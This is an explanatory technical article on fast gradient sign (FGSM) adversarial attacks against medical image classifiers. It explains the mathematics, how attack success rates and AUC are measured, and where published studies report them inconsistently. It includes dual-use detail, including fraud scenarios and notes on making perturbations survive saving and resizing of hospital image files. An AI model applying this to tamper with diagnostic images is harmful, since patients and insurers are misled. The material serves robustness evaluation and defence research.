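# Adversarial success rate under FGSM perturbations in medical image classifiers: measurement, adversarial training and AUC

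## Medical image classifiers, gradient-sign perturbations and AUC

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick way to make one from an image. It adds or subtracts the same small amount at every pixel, whichever raises the model's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method, and according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) it is the most widely used test of its kind. A medical image classifier assigns a diagnosis to an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a similar picture. FGSM can change these diagnoses, often with alterations too faint for a person to see.

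Fraud is one reason for the interest in adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, note that American healthcare cost about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and that fraud was estimated to cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expect insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some procedures, which would give a dishonest clinic a reason to tamper with images. In one of their hypothetical cases, a dermatologist perturbs photographs of borderline moles so that the insurer's software approves surgery. In another, an insurer that must cover eye surgery for every confirmed case of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) perturbs mildly positive images to push them towards a negative result. Swapping in another patient's image would be simpler, but software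 could catch the swap because retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A faint perturbation leaves the patient's identity intact. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, add sabotage as a motive, where the attacker wants to cause a misdiagnosis.

Even without an attacker, a diagnosis that flips when every pixel changes slightly suggests that the model has learned something other than the disease. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, interpret this fragility as a sign that models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. FGSM therefore serves as a stress test, and a harsh one, since no scanner produces noise aimed at a particular model's weak points. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*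 (2026) uses a milder test, natural corruptions, to provide evidence of medical classifiers' trustworthiness alongside their accuracy.

### From an image to a decision

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Ma and colleagues, whose set-up is typical, crop each picture to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values, and rescale the values to run from −1 to 1. The list goes into a neural network, in their case ResNet-50, which had already learned from everyday photographs before they retrained it on medical ones. The network's last layer produces one number z for each possible diagnosis, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

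pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Where the only classes are "ill" and "healthy", the probability of illness serves as the image's score.

A score becomes a decision once someone sets a threshold and treats every image that scores above it as positive. Marra (2024), in *G4 & the balanced metric family*, gives 50% as a common threshold, but hospitals don't have to use it. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, for instance, based its threshold on the cancer detection rate that radiologists achieve when two of them read each scan.

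Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls healthy. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and costs specificity. A small example from radiology shows the exchange, with a human reader in the classifier's place. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, tabulated one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Their counts yield these pairs:

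| Lowest rating that counts as "abnormal" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| 4 | 44 of 51 (86%) | 45 of 58 (78%) |
| 3 | 46 of 51 (90%) | 39 of 58 (67%) |
| 2 | 48 of 51 (94%) | 33 of 58 (57%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and one minus specificity on the horizontal axis. The area under it, the AUC, condenses the curve into one number that no longer depends on any single threshold. Hanley and McNeil explain what the number means. Pick one ill patient and one healthy patient at random; the AUC is the probability that the ill one has the higher score, with ties counting one half:

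AUC = P(score of ill > score of healthy) + ½ · P(scores equal)

The CT data contain 51 × 58 = 2,958 such pairs. The reader ranked 2,642 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is 0.893. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no assumption about their distribution.

Marra reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends AUC as the primary endpoint in studies where groups of clinicians read the same cases with and without a new device. He objects to relying on AUC alone because it doesn't measure how often a positive result is right, and that share can be low when a disease is rare. He gives its range as 50% to 100%, which fits any classifier that does no worse than guessing. By definition, though, AUC can range from 0 to 1, where 0 means that every healthy person scores above every ill one. That result is a real possibility under attack,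 though it would be bizarre on ordinary images.

### The loss, its gradient and FGSM

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. It is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99%, and 4.6 when it gives 1%. During training, an algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss.

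FGSM uses the same calculus but holds the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry gᵢ for each of the 150,528 input values, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i rises. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and may change no value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. For small changes, a first-order (straight-line) expansion of the loss gives

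L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each term of the sum involves a single input value, so the attacker can maximise each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where gᵢ is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The perturbed image and the gain in loss are therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L(x′) − L(x) ≈ ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

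The first formula does not depend on the size of gᵢ. A pixel that hardly influences the diagnosis changes by as much as the most influential one, because the budget limits each pixel separately, and a smaller change at one pixel does not allow a larger change at another.

Any value of ε should be reported with the pixel scale. An ordinary 8-bit image has grey levels from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 (about 0.004) when pixels run from 0 to 1, but 2/255 when they run from −1 to 1, as in Ma and colleagues' inputs.

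### A classifier with four pixels

A linear classifier with four pixel inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each pixel value, on a 0 to 1 scale, by a fixed weight, sums the products, adds a constant of 0.5, and converts the total s into a probability of disease with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, the patient has the disease and the FGSM perturbation size ε is 0.1.

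| Pixel | Value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | FGSM step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.80 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3 | +1.20 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −2 | +0.80 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

Before the attack, s is 0.4 and the probability of disease is 60%, so the classifier correctly classifies the patient as ill at a 50% threshold. Each entry of the loss gradient is the corresponding weight multiplied by −0.40, which is the probability minus one. After the attack, s is −0.4 and the probability is 40%, so the classifier wrongly classifies the patient as healthy. The drop of 0.8 in s equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). The loss rose by 0.40, compared with a first-order prediction of 0.32, because the formula is only approximate for the loss, although s is exactly linear in the input.

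The direction of the perturbation matters a good deal here. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, only two push the probability below 50%, and two more bring it to exactly 50%.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. Under FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, its error rate was 99%, although people can still easily read digits altered by that much.

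### Why tiny changes add up

Changing every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range is a fairly large perturbation, but the attacker has only four pixels to change. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the attack shifts the output of a linear model by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same.

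In a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs on a 0 to 1 scale, each with a weight of magnitude 0.01, an FGSM perturbation of one grey level (ε = 1/255) shifts s by about 5.9, which is enough to lower a 95% probability of disease to 5%. Moving every value by one grey level in a random direction typically shifts s by only about 0.015, because most of the contributions cancel, and the 95% barely changes. The FGSM shift is larger by a factor of √150,528, or roughly 390. This difference explains why a classifier can cope well with ordinary image noise and still fail completely under FGSM.

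The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) note that standard practice gives weights smaller starting values when a layer has more inputs, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs, n. The gain from the attack then grows with √n, not with n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted, so doubling an image's height and width would double the damage rather than quadruple it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for most standard architectures before training begins. Their experiments show that the effect persists after training, though it weakens and can vanish when training penalises large gradients strongly enough. This implies that higher resolution, which ought to help diagnosis, also makes medical image classifiers more vulnerable to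 attack unless training includes such a penalty.

### How far the linear picture holds for deep networks

FGSM is an approximation for deep networks because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is a good one, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their evidence was mostly that the attack works. It changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the scale that network uses. The attack's success alone does not establish their explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. That contradicts the assumption that the network is a single linear function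 near the image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the first-order term dominates in practice, and that average gradient size tracks vulnerability closely. Both findings can be true, because a line may cross many pieces with similar slopes, and then the sum of absolute gradient values still predicts the gain fairly well. But because of these crossings, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, so a deep network that withstands one step may fail against an attacker who takes several.

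Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from their experiments that no attack using gradients alone will do significantly better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

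Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and computes the gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target, which often works because models trained on the same task tend to learn similar functions. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels.

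## How adversarial success rate is defined and calculated

The classifier diagnoses each test image twice, before and after FGSM alters it. Each diagnosis can be correct or incorrect, so the images fall into four groups.

| Diagnosis before the attack | Diagnosis after the attack | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | a |
| Right | Wrong | b |
| Wrong | Right | c |
| Wrong | Wrong | d |

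Researchers combine these counts in different ways and often call the result "attack success rate" whichever way they chose. With N = a + b + c + d images in all, the main versions are:

adversarial success rate = b / (a + b)

error under attack = (b + d) / N

flip rate = (b + c + d′) / N

Here d′ is the number of images that went from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one, which cannot happen with only two classes. Robust accuracy is (a + c) / N, or one minus the error under attack.

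The adversarial success rate is calculated only over images that the classifier got right before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of AI models, uses this definition so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the attacker's score. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) also use it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image classifiers, gives the same formula but treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for one quantity. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, divides by all adversarial examples, which gives the error under attack if the attacker perturbed every test image. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, counted an attack as successful when the prediction changed, which gives a flip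 rate.

Papers disagree on the success rate because they define adversarial examples differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers require the original image to be classified correctly, while others require only that the prediction change. The choice hardly matters for a very accurate classifier. For Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, the error under attack and the success rate are both about 99%. Medical classifiers often misclassify 10% of images or more, and the definitions then give different rates.

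### Converting one rate into another

Let A be the accuracy on unaltered images, S the adversarial success rate, and r the share of initially wrong images that the attack happens to correct. Then

robust accuracy = A(1 − S) + (1 − A)r

If no wrong image becomes right, r is zero and the formula shrinks to

robust accuracy = A(1 − S)

so S = 1 − (robust accuracy / A), and the error under attack is 1 − A(1 − S). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, make this exact by attacking only the images that the classifier gets right and counting all the others as wrong.

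For white-box FGSM, r is usually close to zero because the attack raises the loss on the correct diagnosis, which pushes a misclassified image further from it. An attacker who doesn't know the correct diagnosis may use the model's prediction instead. This pushes a misclassified image away from the wrong diagnosis and, in a two-class problem, towards the correct one.

The shortcut 1 − (robust accuracy / A), where A is accuracy before the attack, understates the success rate S because it ignores r, the share of initially misclassified images that the attack corrects. It equals S − r(1 − A)/A, which is never more than S. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 19 kinds of alteration and found that the shortcut fell short of the true success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average. Their alterations,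 such as overlaid patterns and added noise, do not follow the model's gradient and can correct an answer by luck, so the gap for FGSM should be smaller.

For example, Ma and colleagues' skin-image classifier had an accuracy of 87.62% on ordinary images and 29.98% after FGSM. Taken at face value, those figures give a success rate of 1 − 29.98/87.62 = 65.8% and an error under attack of 70.0%.

Ma and colleagues seem to have calculated accuracy under attack only on images that the classifier had originally got right. The test set had 533 images, and the original accuracy of 87.62% corresponds to 467 of them. The 29.98% accuracy under attack matches 140 out of 467 but no whole number out of 533. The same is true of the accuracies for the other attacks on this classifier, 0.43% and 0.21%, which match 2 and 1 out of 467. If accuracy was calculated this way, 29.98% is one minus the success rate.

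| Quantity | 29.98% of all 533 images | 29.98% of the 467 initially correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial success rate | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Error under attack | 70.0% | 73.7% |
| Flip rate | 57.6% | 61.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 30.0% | 26.3% |

Both columns assume that no image misclassified before the attack was classified correctly after it. The right-hand column fits the counts, so 70.0% is the better estimate of the success rate, although dividing one published accuracy by the other gives 65.8%.

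Success rates are also hard to compare between classifiers, because each is calculated over a different set of correctly classified images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes this point about its own denominators. Suppose one classifier has 95% accuracy and a success rate of 40% against it, and another has 70% accuracy and a success rate of 30%. Under attack, the first diagnoses 57% of all images correctly and the second 49%, even though the success rate against the second is lower.

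### When ordinary errors count as successes

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that success rate has little to do with perturbation size. They tested four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and three vision transformers, which divide it into patches and learn how the patches relate. The images were tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The team ran seven attacks, including FGSM, at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They computed each perturbation on one model and applied it to every model of the same family, for a total of 3,500 configurations (2,240 for the convolutional networks and 1,260 for the transformers).

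The white-box success rate against the convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the perturbation budget grew 16-fold. The success rate of transfer attacks on these networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Across all configurations, the correlation between success rate and overall perturbation size was 0.03.

A simpler explanation for the flat curve is that most of the counted errors came from guessing. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after perturbation, which is the error under attack. They also used weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, without retraining any model on medical images. Models that had never learned to diagnose would be guessing, and guesses are wrong on 80% of images when there are five equally common classes and on 89% when there are nine. These errors would be counted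 at every perturbation budget, which would keep the curve flat.

Curl and colleagues report no accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot subtract the baseline error from their success rates. Some of their other results fit a high baseline error well. In transfer attacks, FGSM and the five multi-step attacks all had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, which is strange for methods of such different strength. Success rates against the transformers on chest X-rays were 100% in both the white-box and transfer settings, as they would be if the models had misclassified every X-ray before any attack.

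Baseline errors don't explain everything, since white-box attacks on the convolutional networks scored about 15 points higher than transfer attacks, a difference the perturbations must have caused. Saturation could also flatten the white-box curve, because if a budget of 2/255 already causes the model to misclassify nearly every image, a larger budget can add few more errors. But saturation can't easily explain transfer attacks that stay below 80% at every budget. Baseline errors more likely explain most of the flatness, and running the same count at ε = 0 would show whether they do.

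For classifiers that have learned their task, the success rate depends strongly on the perturbation budget ε. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' experiment, for example, the FGSM flip rate of an ordinary convolutional network rose from 13.3% to 46.0% as ε increased sixfold. Curl and colleagues are right that a success rate alone does not show how visible the perturbation is, regardless of how the rate changes with ε.

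### What a budget means in grey levels

For an 8-bit image, a budget ε converts to grey levels as follows:

change in grey levels = 255 × ε / (width of the pixel scale)

The pixel scale has a width of 1 if it runs from 0 to 1, and 2 if it runs from −1 to 1. Many programs also subtract an average brightness from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, the standard deviation is about 0.225 of the full range, so one unit on the resulting scale equals about 57 grey levels.

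| Budget | Pixel scale | Largest change in 8-bit grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.0015 | 0 to 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.021 | 0 to 1 | 5.4 |
| 0.021 | ImageNet-normalised | about 1.2 |

The last two rows reflect an ambiguity in the scale of ε. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited a chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19 and described ε = 0.021 as 2.1% of the intensity range, but they had normalised their images with the ImageNet statistics. If the attack worked on the normalised values, the true change was less than a quarter of what they state. Curl and colleagues rescaled their inputs to run from −1 to 1 but don't give the scale of ε, so their largest budget could be 16 grey levels or 32.

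Saving an image in 8 bits can erase a small perturbation. A perturbed image is held in memory as fractional numbers, and saving it rounds each number to a whole grey level. If the original pixel was a whole level and the change is less than half a level, rounding restores the original value. Half a level is about 0.002 on a 0 to 1 scale. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' main perturbation budgets went up to 0.0015, so an attacker couldn't deliver those perturbations by saving the altered tile as an ordinary 8-bit image.

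Ma and colleagues' budget of 1/255, on inputs scaled from −1 to 1, is exactly half an 8-bit pixel level, so its effect on a saved image depends on how the software rounds. Software that drops the fraction undoes every upward change and turns every downward change into a full level. The saved perturbation therefore differs from the one the attacker computed, and only testing the saved file would show whether the attack still works.

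X-ray and CT files commonly hold 12 or 16 bits per pixel, which allows 4,096 or 65,536 levels instead of the 256 in an 8-bit image. A change of 0.0015 of the full range is about 6 levels in a 12-bit file and 98 in a 16-bit file, so it is not lost when the file is saved. It can still be lost if the software converts the image to 8 bits before classifying it.

Converting a CT scan to 8 bits usually keeps only a chosen band of intensities, called a window. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, and a typical window is 1,500 units wide for the lungs but may be 80 for the brain. One 8-bit level then equals 5.9 units in the lung image and 0.3 in the brain image, so the same ε represents very different physical changes.

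Resizing also matters because researchers normally compute the perturbation on the small image that enters the network, often 224 × 224 pixels, while the hospital's file is much larger. An attacker who alters the file needs a pattern that survives shrinking. Averaging cancels opposite changes in neighbouring pixels but preserves a change shared by a whole block. The change in the shrunken image can be smaller than one grey level, provided the software does not round again after shrinking. For example, raising 24 pixels by one level in a block of 64 raises the block's average by 0.375.

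Larger inputs also make the attack easier, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same photographs at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and measured how much a multi-step attack had to distort them for 90% to be misclassified. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change the attack needed fell tenfold from the smallest size to the largest. Success rates at equal ε are therefore hard to compare between models with different input sizes.

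### Targeted attacks and the direction of the error

An untargeted attack succeeds when it causes any wrong diagnosis, while a targeted attack must produce the particular diagnosis the attacker wants. Dong and colleagues divide the number of targeted successes by the total number of images, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. They choose each target at random from the incorrect classes, so only a rare classifier error would give an image its target diagnosis before the attack.

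When every test image has the same target class, the success rate has a larger baseline, because images already classified as the target count as successes. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* tested universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every X-ray. At the larger budget, the targeted success rate was about 100%. Random patterns also reached roughly 30% to 45% when the target was "normal" or "pneumonia". With three classes, an accurate classifier puts about a third of a balanced test set into each class without any attack, so most of the random patterns' success rate probably came from images that already belonged to the target class. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* also counts the share of test images that end up in the target class, so its rates, mostly above 85%, should be compared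 with a baseline too.

With two classes, a successful attack on a correctly classified image can only produce the other diagnosis, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent. The direction of the change still matters to patients. Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 50 ill people and 950 healthy ones, and an attack changes the result for 30 of the ill and 95 of the healthy. The overall success rate is 12.5%, but the attack has hidden the disease in 60% of the ill people. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

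### Success over a range of budgets

The success rate at one perturbation budget ε is a single point on the curve of success rate against ε. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve, because they found that the ranking of two defences could change with ε. For each image, they also use a binary search to look for the smallest ε at which the attack works. The success rate at a given ε is the share of images whose smallest successful ε lies below it. Carlini and colleagues describe a related summary, the average or median of these smallest values, which doesn't require choosing a budget.

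A binary search for the smallest successful budget assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at any larger one. FGSM can violate this because it takes a single step in a direction computed at the starting point, and a longer step may overshoot the region where the classifier is wrong. In Gabriel and Yusuf's audit of 150 X-rays, accuracy under attack rose from 62.0% at ε = 0.021 to 64.0% at ε = 0.043, although they describe the decline as monotonic. Trying a grid of budgets and recording the smallest one that works for each image avoids the problem. An image fooled by a small perturbation also counts as fooled at every larger budget, because the small perturbation is still allowed there.

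In the same audit, the classifier's accuracy levelled off at 34.7% for ε = 0.3, which Gabriel and Yusuf call indistinguishable from random performance. However, accuracy can fall below chance, since an attack that succeeded on every image would reduce it to 0%. The plateau near one third therefore reflects the limits of a single-step attack more than any resistance in the classifier.

### How precise a success rate is

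A success rate from a few hundred images is an estimate, and the Wilson interval is a good way to express its uncertainty. If the attack fools k of n images, p = k/n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the interval is centre ± half-width, where

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' FGSM results for two adversarially trained models, 6.44% and 3.56% of 450 image tiles, correspond to 29 and 16 tiles.

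| Tiles fooled | Rate | Centre | Half-width | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 450 | 6.4% | 6.8% | 2.3 points | 4.5% to 9.1% |
| 16 of 450 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.7 points | 2.2% to 5.7% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools the classifier on none of 450 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would rule out any success in further testing. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 0.85%.

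Gabriel and Yusuf state that they used Wilson intervals, but their published numbers match the Wald formula. For 62.0% accuracy on 150 attacked images, they give 54.2% to 69.8%, where Wilson gives 54.0% to 69.4%. That difference is trivial. A bigger problem is that they print their accuracy on unaltered images, 89.3%, with an interval of zero width, when it should run from 83.4% to 93.3%. If the attack corrected no misclassified images, it fooled the classifier on 41 of the 134 images it had diagnosed correctly, a success rate of 30.6% with an interval of 23.4% to 38.8%. The denominator is 134 because the other 16 images were already misclassified and could not count as successes.

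The intervals for the two pathology models overlap, but this doesn't show that the models are equally robust. Both models classified the same 450 tiles, so a paired test is more informative. McNemar's test uses only the tiles on which the attack fooled one model but not the other, and checks whether it fooled one of them more often than an even split would predict.

The totals of 29 and 16 are not enough to judge whether the difference between the models could be due to chance. If all 16 tiles that fooled the second model also fooled the first, the models differ on 13 tiles, all of which fooled only the first model, and the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance) is about 0.0002. If no tile fooled both, the split is 29 to 16 and the p-value is about 0.07. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the paper reports the number of tiles that fooled both models or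 the result for each tile.

All these calculations treat the tiles as independent, and tiles from one patient are not. They share the same tumour, the same staining and the same scanner, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the next. A common correction divides the number of tiles by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of tiles per patient and ρ is the correlation between tiles from the same patient. With 10 tiles per patient and ρ = 0.5, 450 tiles carry only as much information as 82 independent ones, and the interval around 6.4% widens to about 3% to 14%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues drew their tiles from a group of 249 patients, so the average was at least 1.8 tiles per patient. At that average the same ρ would leave about 320 effective tiles. Analysts can also resample whole patients at random, many times over, and see how much the success rate varies. Two eyes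 of one person, or several X-rays from one hospital stay, call for the same treatment.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. Retraining the same network from a different random start gives a somewhat different classifier, and measuring how much the success rate varies requires training the network several times.

### What a report of a success rate should state

- The formula, and the number of images in its denominator.
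- Accuracy on unaltered images, which is the same test at ε = 0.
- ε with its pixel scale, the input resolution, and whether the attack was still effective after saving the image in its file format.
- Whether the attack was white-box or transfer, targeted or untargeted, and whether it used the true diagnosis or the model's own prediction.
- Results at several budgets, separately for ill and healthy patients.
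- A confidence interval, the number of patients, and the number of training runs.
- For comparisons between models, how many images fooled both and how many fooled only one.

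## What an attack does to AUC

The success rate measures how often an attack moves a patient's score across the decision threshold, while AUC depends only on how the patients' scores rank. An attack can therefore have a large effect on one and little effect on the other.

### Why AUC falls below 0.5

White-box FGSM lowers the classifier's predicted probability of illness for ill patients and raises it for healthy ones. The two groups' scores move towards each other, and a strong enough attack makes every healthy patient score higher than every ill one, which reduces AUC to 0.

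Random noise blurs the differences between patients, so AUC drifts towards 0.5, the value for guessing. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues compared FGSM with noise on retinal photographs. They computed FGSM perturbations on a substitute model and, as a control, shuffled each perturbation's values to new positions in the image. The most damaging FGSM budget cut the target model's AUC from 0.88 on clean images to 0.24, while the shuffled perturbation cut it only to 0.86. At twice that budget, the AUC under FGSM rose back to 0.30, probably because a single long step overshoots.

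*Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024) reports a similar fall, with several attacks lowering a classifier's AUC from 0.704 to between 0.205 and 0.531. The paper describes values below 0.5 as "opposite" diagnoses and 0.5 as random. "Opposite" is apt because a reversed ranking still contains diagnostic information, and anyone who knew that the attacker had altered every image could reverse the scores and turn an AUC of 0.205 into 0.795. But calling 0.5 random is misleading, because an attack that lowers the AUC from 0.7 to 0.2 takes it through 0.5 while still moving scores in a consistent direction.

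An attack that uses the model's own predictions instead of the correct diagnoses lowers AUC less, because it moves the scores of misdiagnosed patients toward the correct diagnosis.

### Equal success rates, different AUCs

Suppose two classifiers each score three ill and three healthy patients, with a threshold of 0.5. An attack then shifts every score by the same amount toward the wrong class.

| Model | Shift | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | Success rate | AUC |
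|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | – | 1.00 |
| A | 0.12 | 0.78, 0.58, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.42, 0.22 | 2 of 6 | 0.89 |
| A | 0.31 | 0.59, 0.39, 0.29 | 0.76, 0.61, 0.41 | 4 of 6 | 0.11 |
| B | none | 0.95, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | – | 1.00 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.83, 0.40, 0.39 | 0.17, 0.16, 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.64, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.34 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

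At a shift of 0.12, the models have the same success rate but different AUCs. Model B's success rate is the same at both shifts, although its AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.33.

A shift of d changes a diagnosis when the patient's score lies within d of the threshold. It reverses the ranking of an ill and a healthy patient when the ill patient's score is higher by less than 2d, since each score moves d toward the other. Two of model B's ill patients have scores just above the threshold but far above those of every healthy patient, so a small shift changes their diagnoses but still leaves them ranked above the healthy patients.

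Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, turn the 2d rule into a guarantee. They build a network whose score cannot change by more than the length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, unlike FGSM's limit on each pixel). Whatever the attack, a perturbation of length ε then leaves an AUC of at least

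P(score of positive case > score of negative case + 2ε)

Their printed integral appears to have the sign of 2ε reversed, which would make the guaranteed AUC rise as the attack grows.

Sensitivity and specificity after the attack, Se′ and Sp′, also set limits on AUC. An ill patient above the threshold and a healthy one below it are always in the right order. An ill patient below it and a healthy one above it are always in the wrong order. Therefore

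Se′ × Sp′ ≤ AUC under attack ≤ 1 − (1 − Se′)(1 − Sp′)

For model B, Se′ is one third and Sp′ is 1 at both shifts, so AUC may lie anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00, and the two shifts give the two extremes. If the attack makes every diagnosis wrong, both limits are 0 and AUC must be 0, as it was under the strongest attacks by Finlayson and colleagues. This is probably why *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) found that AUC and accuracy generally follow each other, "especially for white-box attacks". Powerful attacks reduce both measures to their minimum, while weaker attacks make them diverge.

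The limits can also be used to identify which patients an attack hurt. One of Finlayson and colleagues' transfer attacks on skin images left the classifier with an accuracy of 37.9% and an AUC of 0.071. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so one of the two was at least 37.9%. Their product cannot exceed the AUC, so the other was at most 19%.

Accuracy can also stay high when AUC falls sharply. As a control, the same team pasted patches of ordinary images onto chest X-rays. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.1%, and AUC from 0.937 to 0.539. This can happen when most of the X-rays are from healthy patients, because a classifier that labels nearly everyone healthy still has high accuracy.

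### An AUC made from yes-or-no decisions

It is possible to calculate an "AUC" from final decisions instead of scores. All patients with the same decision are then tied, and counting each tie as half gives

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Ma and colleagues seem to have done this for their skin-image classifier. As explained earlier, their accuracies under attack appear to cover only the 467 images that the classifier got right before the attack. Splitting these into 385 images of one class and 82 of the other reproduces every AUC they published for this classifier.

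| Test | Larger class correct | Smaller class correct | Average of the two rates | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 385 of 398 | 82 of 135 | 78.74% | 78.74% |
| FGSM | 135 of 385 | 5 of 82 | 20.58% | 20.58% |
| PGD | 1 of 385 | 1 of 82 | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| Two other multi-step attacks | 1 of 385 | 0 of 82 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

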